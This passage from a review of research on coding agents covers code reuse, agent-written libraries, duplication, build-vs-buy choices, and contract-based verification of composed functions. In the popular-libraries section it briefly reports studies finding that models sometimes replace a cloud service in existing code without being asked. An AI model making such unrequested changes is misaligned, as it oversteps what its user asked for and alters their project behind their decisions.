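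Ordinary importing may still be useful, because pandas is documented and was designed for strangers to use, whereas most of LEGO's components came out of the middle of other programs. How the researchers prepared the components also mattered. When they instead gave the system similar files from other projects and a general editing step, it scored only 0.353.

Adapting a component seems to be easier than planning a package. When GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, handled adaptation and diagnosis, the system kept 95.1% of its score and cost 24.0% less. Replacing the main model with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 cut the score by more than half.

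The most serious doubt about LEGO's result is that some of its components came from the same repositories as the tasks, so the system could sometimes retrieve code from the project it was rebuilding. Without those components, the score fell from 0.513 to 0.474. When the researchers built a new library from entirely separate repositories, the gain over test feedback alone was 0.135 instead of 0.195, about a third smaller.

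The overlap also affects the claim that reuse helps most on large packages. Jin and colleagues emphasise that the percentage gain over test feedback rises steadily with size, from 30.7% on the smallest packages to 162.0% on the largest. The absolute gain is 0.16 on the smallest packages and about 0.2 on all the others. Without components from the same repositories, the absolute gain stays at 0.16 on the smallest packages but falls to 0.09 on the largest. The percentage gain is still higher on the large packages, but mainly because models score so low there without reuse.

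Large packages also bring back the problem of finding parts, which Krueger described in 1992. For the largest packages, the library had at least one candidate for 56.7% of the modules, yet LEGO put adapted components into only 13.0% of the modules. LEGO often failed to use a component because it never looked for one; it searched the library about 23 times per package, although these packages had 119 modules on average.

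LEGO also improved results on three benchmarks designed by other researchers. Jin and colleagues first removed every component they could trace to those tasks, which left candidates for only about a third of the modules. On the Python version of RepoZero, the score rose from 53.8 with test feedback to 62.9 with LEGO. The relative gains on the three benchmarks were between 14.9% and 17.6%, far below the 61.4% on LEGO's own benchmark. These smaller gains probably better indicate how much LEGO would help with an unfamiliar job, although they reflect diagnosis as well as reuse.

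### Libraries that agents write for other agents

Agents increasingly work with code that other agents wrote. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can design a library that makes this work easier. The agent designs the library in advance, from a list of required capabilities and two or three sample problems, whereas systems such as DreamCoder extract a library from programs they have already written.

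In LibraryDesignBench, an agent has four hours to write a library. Three less capable models then use it to write programs, with an hour for each. The benchmark covers 15 kinds of library and 242 programs in four languages. One of the libraries, for Rust, interprets the commands and options that a user types after a program's name. The three models use it to write 13 command-line tools. They also write the same tools with clap, the established human-written library for this job, and with no library.

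The score for each program depends on both correctness and simplicity:

score = 100 × q² × ρ

q is the share of tests that the program passes, and ρ is its simplicity relative to a reference solution that experts prepared using the human-written library. The researchers compare the program and the reference on lines of code, number of branches, number of branches weighted by nesting, and a count of operators and names. For each measure, they divide the reference's figure by the program's and cap the result at 1, then average the four results. A program with twice the reference's figure on every measure has a ρ of 0.5.

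Squaring q gives more weight to correctness. A program that passes 80% of its tests and is as simple as the reference scores 64. One that passes every test but is one and a half times as large scores 67.

These are average results for some of the libraries, with simplicity also multiplied by 100:

| Library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
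| Written by people | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $0.16 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

Libraries made almost no difference to correctness. The models passed 86.4% of the tests without a library, slightly more than with the human-written libraries, but within the margin of error. The large differences in score come from simplicity.

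The measure of simplicity favours libraries in two ways. The reference solutions use a library, and the measure doesn't count library code. An agent can therefore make a program look simpler by moving code into the library, even if the total code grows. Leaving out the library's code is reasonable when 20 programs share it, but much less so when only one program uses it.

Libraries also cost money to write and use. Writing each library with Opus 5.5 cost an average of $9.62, and programs that used one cost $0.17 each, compared with $0.10 for programs written without one. The models processed far more text with a library, presumably in part because they had to read the library first. Any savings would have to come later, if shorter programs are easier to maintain, but LibraryDesignBench doesn't measure maintenance.

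Opus 5.5's libraries scored 2.3 points higher than the human-written ones, but this doesn't show that it is a better designer than people. On 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main ideas of the established library. Unlike the human authors, they also saw a few of the problems in advance. The harness matters too. Claude Fable 5.1's libraries scored 47.5 when it worked in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent and 39.9 when it worked in Claude Code.

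A poor library can be worse than none. DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries lowered the average score by about three points. In Haskell, scores were lower with agent-written libraries than with no library in about 70% of the 33 combinations of designer and task.

### Why agents wrote too much code

Even with the best libraries, the programs were much larger than the reference solutions. To find out why, Orlanski and colleagues collected 810 programs that were larger than the reference solution and failed some of their tests. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, look for the smallest change to the library that would have prevented the extra code.

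In 64% of the cases, the library had something close to the necessary feature, but it was too rigid to adapt or took too much code to use. The feature was missing altogether in only 14%. In most of the remaining cases, the library already offered a simpler way that the agent hadn't found.

The Rust command-line library is an example. Many command-line tools let users shorten an option, so that `--verb` works like `--verbose`. Agents were told to include everything that users would reasonably expect, but 24 of the 33 libraries they wrote didn't make this easy. On problems that needed the feature, those libraries scored 16.7 points lower than the others. Orlanski and colleagues often saw agents implement only the core functions named in the specification. This supports Nesbitt's argument that much of a mature library's value lies in things nobody thought to specify.

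The percentages are approximate. One model judged each case once, with no human check. It also had to attribute every problem to the library, even when the agent using the library had made a mistake.

The agents that used the libraries were also partly responsible, since they wrote too much code even with the human-written libraries. When the prompt only asked GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library and write little code, it didn't open the library in 24% of trials. It usually searched for function names it already expected, so it missed features it didn't know about. Detailed instructions to match each requirement with a library function raised its programs' simplicity score from 48.7 to 60.4 but didn't make them more correct. More reasoning did make them more correct. Luna passed 51.4% of the tests at its low reasoning setting and 84.5% at its high one, where it read 15 library files instead of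 two.

Better instructions for the designer also helped a little. Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to sketch the programs that would use its library before designing it, to include runnable examples, and to have other agents try the library. In the command-line library, this replaced chains of small calls with single calls that did a whole task. The average score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, while the cost of designing a library nearly doubled.

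### Why only one experiment found a gain in correctness

LEGO's components made programs pass many more tests, while the libraries in LibraryDesignBench made almost no difference. One reason is that LEGO's tasks are larger. The packages in its benchmark average 44 modules, and without components the best model scored less than a third of the possible total. The programs in LibraryDesignBench are small enough for three inexpensive models to pass 86.4% of the tests without a library, which leaves much less room for improvement.

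Orlanski and colleagues also made sure that every problem could be solved without a library. An agent wrote a library-free version of each solution, and both versions had to pass the same tests. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes tasks that depend on a library because an agent could hardly write the code itself. Their result resembles what Singla and Davis found when they replaced JavaScript packages with local code.

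Task size can't be the whole explanation, because LEGO also raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the smallest packages, from 0.525 to 0.686. The experiments also differ in whether the agent can change the parts. In LibraryDesignBench the library is read-only, so an agent has to write extra code around anything that doesn't fit. The closest equivalent in the LEGO experiment is the setup with unchanged components, which didn't improve the overall score either. Despite the different headline results, fixed parts did little for correctness in both experiments, and awkward interfaces seem to have been a large part of the problem.

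The researchers also measured different things. Jin and colleagues counted passed tests but didn't measure the size or simplicity of the rebuilt packages. Because LEGO copies its components, a package built with it could pass more tests and still be harder to maintain. LibraryDesignBench would penalise extra code in a program, but its tasks are too easy to show whether a library lets an agent build something it otherwise couldn't.

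ProgramBench's tasks are hard enough to test how much importing packages helps on large jobs, but its agents couldn't download any. A follow-up experiment could give agents the original programs' dependencies while still withholding the source code.

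## Whether coding agents reuse code or write it again

In the LEGO and LibraryDesignBench experiments, researchers decided whether an agent would have ready-made parts. In ordinary work, the parts usually exist in the project's own files or in a package registry, and the agent decides whether to use them. Its choice matters even when the program works, because a team that keeps two versions of the same function has to fix any bug they share in both.

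### Five tasks in one project

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that follows these decisions over time. It has 75 chains of five tasks, set in five established Python libraries, including seaborn. In each task, the agent adds a file with three new functions. Every task starts in a fresh session, so the agent has no memory of earlier tasks, but the files it wrote stay in the project. By the fifth task, it can use twelve functions of its own as well as the library's.

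GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the tasks. For each one, it chose related internal functions from the library, then wrote instructions, tests and a reference solution that calls those functions. From the second task on, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier tasks. The instructions list the agent's own earlier functions and encourage it to reuse them, but never name the library functions, so the agent has to find those itself.

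Every existing function that the reference solution calls is a target. An agent has read a target if it opened at least one line of the target's code during the task, and has reused the target if its new code calls it. A program checks for reuse by parsing the new code and looking for references to the target. A comment that mentions the target doesn't count, and neither does a function that the agent rewrote under the same name.

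New code counts as duplicating a target if it doesn't call the target but calls at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. Suppose an existing function totals the week's sales by calling four others, which read the file, drop the refunds, convert the currencies and add up the amounts. A new function that calls those four directly is a duplicate, but one that calls only three of them (75%) is not. The rule applies only to targets that call at least three other functions.

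Ma and colleagues tested four models, each in two harnesses. These are averages over the eight combinations:

| | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets the agent reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions it reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Over the same tasks, the share of tests that the agents' code passed barely moved.

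Reading fell by more than half, but reuse of library functions fell by only about three percentage points. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents picked up the right calls from code they had written earlier, which would make rereading the library unnecessary. The duplication figure includes every chain that has ever had a duplicate, so it can only rise. If each task had independently carried a 13.8% chance of a new duplicate, about 52% of chains would have had one by the fifth task. The agents therefore seem to have duplicated code at a fairly steady rate.

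The decline in agents' reuse of their own functions does look real, and it appears in all eight combinations. The choice also became harder, because the instructions listed three earlier functions for the second task and twelve for the fifth.

Results varied more between models than between harnesses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the OpenCode harness reused 75.7% of library targets and 86.4% of its own, and its code passed 91.6% of the tests. Qwen3.7 Plus reused about half of the library targets and two thirds of its own, and its code passed about 72% of the tests. A stronger model might reuse more code and pass more tests without either causing the other. The experiment did not include Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the best current agents may reuse more.

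### Why agents rewrote functions they had read

Every combination opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions, so the agents can't have overlooked their own earlier work. In one chain, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a function that subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The next task was to summarize values adjusted this way by category, and the instructions listed the function. The agent read the function's full code, then wrote the same logic again. The new file passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution.

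Ma and colleagues then varied what the instructions said about earlier tasks, using Qwen3.7 Plus in OpenCode:

| Information about earlier tasks | Own functions reused | Chains with duplicates after five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of functions with their inputs and outputs | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% |

The share of tests passed stayed between 70% and 72% throughout. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents have the information to build on existing code but aren't inclined to. However, the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse those functions, and the source code didn't. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of the list from that of the encouragement.

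The way a function is shown to a coding agent may also affect whether the agent reuses it or rewrites it. A list of inputs and outputs presents the function as something to call. Full source code also gives the model a text to imitate, and a language model can write an altered copy with hardly more effort than a call.

However, the agent reused fewer of the library's functions when it had the list (50.5%) than when it had no information (58.9%). It also opened fewer files per task (13.5 instead of 27.7).

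The benchmark's rule against modifying existing files probably also contributed to the rewriting. A programmer who finds a function that nearly fits will often change it, or move the useful part into a new function for both callers to share. The agents could only call the old function as it was or write another. In the seaborn example, the earlier function returned its results as rows of plain values, as the earlier task required. To reuse it, the agent would have had to take those rows apart and regroup them by category. LEGO's components also helped little when the system couldn't change them.

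An agent may also have good reason to avoid its earlier code. On average, the agents' code passed every test in 47% of tasks, so many of the functions they could have reused were faulty. The agents never saw the test results, but they could notice a fault while reading the code. The rules didn't allow them to repair it, and RepoReuse would count a corrected rewrite as a failure to reuse.

### Copies in real projects

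Studies of real repositories disagree about whether AI-written code contains more duplication than human code. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests (code changes proposed for review) from crewAI, a Python project. They used a model to represent each function as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for functions that do similar things, and scored each pull request by how closely any of its new functions resembled an existing one. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

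Agents' scores were therefore 1.87 times as high. The score depends only on the closest match, so a pull request that adds more functions tends to score higher, and the ratio doesn't show how much more code agents duplicated. Reviewers expressed less anger and disgust about agents' pull requests than about people's, which suggests that duplication rarely annoyed them or that they didn't notice it.

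In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that duplicated lines made up 14.29% of AI-written code and 27.57% of human-written code. They identified the AI code from comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared it with older human code of similar size from the same projects.

The two results are compatible because the methods detect different kinds of copy. Mao and colleagues used a tool that finds repeated text. People often duplicate a function by pasting it, which leaves the text largely unchanged. Models tend to write a new version that does the same thing but is worded differently, which such a tool misses. Most of the code in this sample also came from chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and developers had chosen to keep and label it, so it may be weak evidence about agents that edit a project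 by themselves.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) suggests that agents' code becomes more redundant over time. In its 36 problems, agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change. The share of redundant code rose faster than in a sample of Python projects that people maintain. Prompts that asked for better code improved the first version but didn't stop the quality from declining as agents extended it.

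### Writing a cache instead of installing one

Agents also choose between writing code and using something from outside the project. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 open requests that named no products, such as "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". The requests covered 20 categories of tool. The agent worked in four new projects and answered each applicable request three times. Other Claude Code agents then read the responses and recorded the main choice in each.

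Their company, Amplifying, repeated the requests with newer models in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026. The share of choices that were custom code roughly doubled:

| Model | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% |
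| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% |

A cache stores recent results so that a program needn't fetch or compute them again. The sales program could use one to look up each exchange rate only once. Many developers use Redis, a separate program that keeps such data in memory and can serve several programs at once. Asked to "add caching" to a small Python service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the service, with a note that this suits a program running as a single process and that the developer could switch to Redis later.

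That is a sound answer for a new project. If the service later runs as several processes, each will have its own cache, and a customer might see an old price from one and a new price from another. Redis avoids this because all the processes share one store. Each of the 16 caches that Fable wrote came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement. About a third of all its custom builds came with a similar note naming a product that could replace them later.

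Fable still used outside services where code alone can't replace them. It chose Stripe for every payment request and GitHub Actions for every request to automate testing and releases. PostgreSQL remained the usual database. Amplifying argues that models replace whatever they can rebuild with a small amount of code. Convenience for the agent also plays a part. In one project, Fable wrote its own login code because the service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create", although a person could have created the account in a few minutes.

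"Custom code" is a broad label in these studies. In February, Ong and Vikati counted Python login systems as custom because they used no outside login service, even though the agent had built them with the packages passlib and python-jose. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of a move away from services than from libraries.

The automated extraction also makes mistakes. Ong and Vikati checked 50 custom choices by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine. Newer models gave a clear choice more often, which could have distorted the comparison, but the rise remains when all responses are counted, from about 10% for the three older models together to 20% for Fable. Four starter projects in Python and JavaScript are a narrow sample, and agents may choose differently in large established projects. Amplifying sells private versions of the benchmark to software vendors, so it benefits when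 vendors worry about the results.

The developer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026), drawing on his own experience, concludes instead in *The Building Block Economy* that AI is best at gluing together proven components and prefers to do so. His claim holds for most of Fable's choices, nearly four fifths of which were existing tools, but the trend across the five models is away from existing tools.

### Popular libraries

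When models do import a library, they tend to pick a popular one. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 tasks from BigCodeBench without naming a library. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across all the tasks. None used Polars, a newer alternative to pandas, although its GitHub following was growing twice as fast as that of pandas.

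The models also imported libraries they may not have needed. In 35–45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, a library for numerical work, the reference solution didn't use it. Some of these imports may still have been reasonable, since a task can have several good solutions. The prompt also told the models to use at least one outside library, even for tasks that Python can do without one, such as averaging random whole numbers. Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they tried more permissive prompts on two of the models.

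Twist and colleagues asked models which programming language would be best for each of several projects. In only seven of the 40 combinations of model and project was the top recommendation the language that the model mostly used. The models usually recommended a language faster than Python and then wrote Python.

All eight models date from 2022 to 2024. Other studies cited in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) also found that models overlook less popular libraries that would do the same job and sometimes replace a cloud service in existing code without being asked.

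Coding agents may overuse NumPy yet write caches by hand because both options need little setup. NumPy is often already installed and takes one line to import. A handwritten cache avoids Redis, which needs another program to be running before the code works.

### Whether instructions change the choice

A developer can write preferences, such as using existing libraries where possible, into a file that the agent reads before each task. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, plan to test whether this works. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

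Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex will work on five programs, including a web server and a data store modelled on Redis, in both Python and JavaScript. Each program has five stages, each with at least one function that the agent can either import from a package or write itself. The main comparison is between agents with no instruction, agents with a file telling them to prefer existing libraries, and agents with a file telling them to prefer custom code. Other comparisons test whether a prohibition works better than a preference, whether a tool for searching package registries leads to more imports, and whether agents tell the user about every package they add.

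The researchers published the plan in June 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. The baseline will need careful interpretation. Programmers often write their own versions of such programs as an exercise, so an agent might take a request for a Redis-like store as a request to write everything. That would raise the share of custom code in every condition, but comparing the conditions would still be informative. The closest evidence so far is the RepoReuse experiment in which a list of functions and some encouragement more than doubled reuse.

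### When rewriting is a fault

The case against rewriting a function is strongest when the original is in the same project, because calling it doesn't add an outside dependency with its own supplier, licence and download. Separate copies make sense mainly when the two uses are likely to diverge. For example, a sales report and a tax report might round amounts the same way this year but later need different rules.

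Agents may be able to maintain the copies because they can make repetitive edits quickly, but they first have to find every copy. In RepoReuse, the agents read only about a third of the relevant library code by the fifth task. Nobody has yet measured how much maintenance work such copies add. Ma and colleagues did not ask an agent to fix a bug in duplicated logic. Mao and colleagues found that AI-written code needed more follow-up edits over 90 days than human code, but it also contained fewer copied lines, so copying can't easily explain the difference.

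The main question about outside code is who will maintain it. *You can build it, but should you?* (Gureckis, 2026) takes its main example from psychology experiments run in web browsers. Participants refresh the page mid-trial, press the back button or lose their connection. Shared frameworks such as jsPsych handle these events because many laboratories have run into them. If an agent writes a new program for every experiment, a mistake in one laboratory's randomisation won't come to light when another laboratory runs a similar study. Reviewers also have to read each program from the first line to learn how the researchers collected the data.

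Gureckis argues that even if agents soon do all this checking, fixing a bug once for everybody will waste less effort than fixing it separately in every copy. He accepts generated code for quick demonstrations and exploratory scripts. He also thinks agents could strengthen shared software by making it easier for researchers to turn private fixes into tested contributions.

Swanson applies the same reasoning to companies. Five teams with a similar problem may generate five programs that behave differently and repeat the same security holes. He would build something new only if existing tools don't meet the need, or if the need is important enough to justify owning the code for years. But he also lists the risks of dependencies, including maintainers who abandon them, incompatible licences, and APIs far larger than the user needs.

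The opposing case is based on these drawbacks. In March 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI projects use. According to *litellm Supply Chain Attack*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded that programmers should reconsider whether dependencies are good and increasingly have a model write simple functions instead.

The maintenance argument also depends on users benefiting from the cases a mature library handles. Someone who uses one small part of the library in one way may never encounter most of them. If the sales program runs once a week, it can keep that week's exchange rates in a few lines of its own code. Redis would give the owner another program to install, secure and update, and she would gain nothing from its ability to serve many processes. Singla and Davis's replacements for JavaScript packages worked because each project likewise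 needed only a few stable functions.

Some short pieces of code can do a great deal of harm, so size alone isn't enough to decide whether an agent should write its own. A faulty cache usually causes a visible problem, such as an old price or a slow page, but a faulty login system can appear to work perfectly until somebody breaks in. Fable wrote its own login code in 64% of its answers, more often than it wrote its own cache. Amplifying advises developers to accept caches that agents write themselves but to check the login code carefully.

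## Testing and proving that combined parts work

Whether an agent installs a package, copies a function or writes its own, the parts of the finished program have to work together. Two parts can each work as intended and still fail in combination because their developers made false assumptions about the rest of the program.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe building Aesop, a system that generates design tools for software architects, at Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted to assemble its foundations from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for broadcasting events between programs, and a system that lets one program call functions in another. All four were in C or C++, their source code was available, and several projects had already used each of them. The team expected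 to need six months and one person-year. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and at first it needed several minutes to save a diagram of about 20 objects.

Garlan and colleagues traced nearly all their problems to conflicting assumptions, which they sorted into four kinds:

- Some concerned the components themselves. Three of the packages had their own event loop, the code that waits for something to happen and then calls the right function. The three loops were incompatible, so the team had to take the graphics toolkit's loop apart and change it to check for the broadcast system's events as well.
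- Some concerned the connections. One communication system expected text and the other expected simple C data, but Aesop's tools mostly handled references to objects. Translating between these forms slowed down every call to the database.
- Some concerned the overall structure. The database's developers had assumed that tools would work independently, so one tool's transaction locked the others out. Aesop's tools delegated work to each other and could have ended up waiting for each other forever. The team wrote its own transaction manager.
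- Some concerned the order of construction. Several packages came with a build process that treated the rest of the program as ordinary finished code, although other packages had generated some of it.

The team recommended that developers document such assumptions, but noted that developers lacked a proper vocabulary for this. A function's documentation may list the inputs it accepts, but there is no usual place to record which part should control the program. In a 2009 follow-up, Garlan and colleagues wrote that mismatch remained an important concern.

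### Old code on a new rocket

An unstated assumption in reused code destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's navigation units ran practically the same software as those of Ariane 4. One part aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this let Ariane 4 restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature.

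During those seconds, the software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always fitted. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large. The conversion failed, and the navigation unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the rocket broke up.

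Engineers had known that conversions of seven variables could fail in this way. They protected four but left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so the software could meet its specification and still be unsuitable for the rocket.

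### Two correct functions and a wrong total

The same thing can happen in two lines of the sales program. Suppose one function, `week_total`, adds up the week's sales and returns the answer in cents, as programmers often do to avoid rounding errors. Another, `headline`, takes a number of euros and writes the first line of the email. For sales of €1,250, `week_total` correctly returns 125000. Given 1250, `headline` correctly writes "Sales this week: €1,250". The glue code passes the result of one to the other:

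```python
message = headline(week_total(sales))
```

The accountant reads that the firm sold €125,000 worth of goods. Neither function has a bug, so no test of either one alone can find the error. Type checking can't find it either, because both values are plain numbers.

A contract makes the missing information explicit. It states what a component requires from its caller, called the precondition, and what it guarantees in return, called the postcondition. If S is the week's sales in euros, the two contracts might be:

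- `week_total` requires a list of sales in euros and guarantees that its result is 100 × S.
- `headline` requires a number n that is at least zero and guarantees a message that shows n euros.

The whole program should produce a message that shows S euros. The first contract makes n equal to 100 × S, so the second guarantees a message that shows 100 × S euros. The two amounts are equal only if the firm sold nothing, so the proof fails. If the glue code first divides the total by 100, the message shows S euros.

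The proof still isn't complete, because `headline` requires a number that is at least zero and the contract for `week_total` doesn't guarantee one. In a week when refunds exceed sales, S is negative. The programmer might never have thought to test such a week, but she can't complete the proof until she handles that case, perhaps by writing a separate message for weeks with a net refund.

To prove that any chain of functions works, a verifier must show that what is true before each call implies what the called function requires, and that the functions' guarantees together imply what the whole program should do. It doesn't have to check the code inside the functions again. *VERDICT* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for writing contracts, gives the example of a function `reverse` that reverses a list by repeatedly calling `swap`, which exchanges two entries. The contract for `swap`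 requires permission to write to both positions and guarantees that the two values change places and nothing else changes. To prove `reverse` correct, the verifier checks the requirement at the call to `swap` and then relies on the guarantee.

Without the guarantee that nothing else changes, the verifier would have to assume that `swap` might have altered any other data it could reach. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) explains why it is safe to replace a function with its contract. The contract allows a set of possible results for each input, and proving that the function meets the contract shows that its actual result is always in that set. If the calling program works for every allowed result, it must work for the actual one.

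A contract for Ariane's software could have required that the velocity-related value fit into 16 bits. Engineers would then have had to show that it did on the new trajectory, which they couldn't have done. The Inquiry Board similarly recommended that every mission-critical device come with a declaration of its limitations, and concluded that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

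### What tests and proofs establish

The sales example shows how much depends on whether somebody checks the parts or the whole:

| Check | What success establishes | Result for the original sales program |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of each function | Each function works on the tested inputs | Both functions pass |
| Test of the whole program | The connected parts work on the tested inputs | An ordinary week reveals the wrong unit but not the problem with refunds |
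| Proof of each function | Each function meets its contract on every permitted input | Both functions pass |
| Proof of the whole program | The program meets its specification on every permitted input, if the contracts of its parts hold | The proof fails because of the wrong unit, and again because of refunds |

Whole-program tests are still necessary after a proof. A proof uses only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and a test with the real components can expose one that everybody missed. Ariane 5's engineers planned to include the real navigation units in their simulations of complete flights. In 1992 they decided to simulate the units with other software instead, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests. The Inquiry Board accepted the engineers' arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on tests of the unit alone or on its record with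 Ariane 4. After the accident, investigators ran the navigation software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

Most libraries have no contracts, which makes it difficult to prove that programs using them are correct. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) describes a tool that proposes contracts for a library's functions, tests them, and then tries to prove the calling program correct using the contracts that pass. This worked for 38 or 41 of 43 programs, depending on the kind of contract, when a language model proposed the contracts, and for 19 or 21 when a conventional learning algorithm did. The proofs depend on how well the library is tested, because a false contract could pass the tests and allow the tool to prove something false about the program.

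### Language models and chains of functions

Writing contracts by hand takes expertise, so *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write them for functions that depend on each other. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each function meets its contract.

To build the benchmark, the researchers took Python functions from a collection of programming puzzles and chained two to five of them together, so that each function's output became the next one's input. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the chains into Dafny and added contracts, revising them up to ten times when verification failed. This worked for 564 of 1,200 programs, and the researchers kept 300. They then deleted the contracts and asked 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, to write new ones. A model succeeded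 if the whole program passed verification.

The final version of DafnyCOMP (Xu et al., 2026) adds 100 programs with branching structures. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, models had produced verified programs more than 58% of the time. On DafnyCOMP's chains, the best model succeeded on 2% of the programs even with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%. Independent errors alone wouldn't explain this drop. A model that succeeded on each function with probability 0.58 would complete about 20% of three-function chains and 7% of five-function chains.

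However, the benchmarks set different tasks. DafnyBench, an earlier benchmark, keeps each function's contract and removes hints inside the code that help the verifier finish the proof, while DafnyCOMP removes the contracts. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of writing contracts, even for a single function. Removing the contracts from the same functions one at a time would give a fairer comparison.

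In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by cause, using automated analysis and checking a tenth of the cases by hand. The largest group, 39.2%, involved contracts that didn't fit together. In one program, a function called `digitSum` correctly added up a number's digits, but its contract didn't state that the result is never negative. The next function required a nonnegative number. The verifier relies only on the contract, so it couldn't prove that the call was allowed and rejected a program that would have run correctly. This kind of error is much safer than accepting a faulty program.

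In another 21.7% of failures, the model's annotations contradicted the code. One model's output included the assertion that 0 is at least 1. In 14.1%, the reasoning failed over repeated steps, for example when a statement about a loop was true at the start but not after every pass. The remaining quarter included syntax errors and proofs that timed out.

Passing verification can also prove little, because a verifier can accept a contract that guarantees almost nothing or one whose precondition no input satisfies. *Partial Contracts Suffice* counts a proof that covers no cases as inconclusive rather than successful.

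Xu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the failures reflected a basic limit of the models' architecture, but that now looks doubtful, at least for proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 proof tasks from nine software systems written in Rust, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them. It also completed 87% of 460 tasks in a version without lemmas, although these cost an average of $52 each instead of about $14. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that newer models raised the best score on DafnyBench from about 68% to 89%. But these results mainly measure whether a model can find a proof once the specification exists, while DafnyCOMP tests whether it can work out what each function must guarantee to the others.

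Newer systems address that problem by looking at callers as well as the functions they call. The usual method starts with functions that call nothing else and works upwards, so a model may write the contract for `digitSum` before the caller's requirements are available. In *VERDICT*, several agents write contracts at the same time, based on assumptions about each other's functions, and revise either contract when those assumptions conflict. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) starts with the requirements of the whole library and works down, so that each function guarantees what its callers need. Its system proved that 259 C functions were free of memory errors under stated assumptions. It also proved that the code for a data structure and a digital-signature scheme gives correct results.

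Checking function by function helps less when the contracts are informal. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) had models summarise each C function in ordinary language and use the summaries to judge whether whole programs were free of memory errors. Compared with reading each program as a whole, this reduced wrong answers on one set of 1,711 programs from 153 to 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 311 to 208 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but increased them from 107 to 168 for a small version of Qwen. No verifier checks the summaries, so if one omits a condition, later steps can build on the mistake.

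### Proofs for 123 libraries

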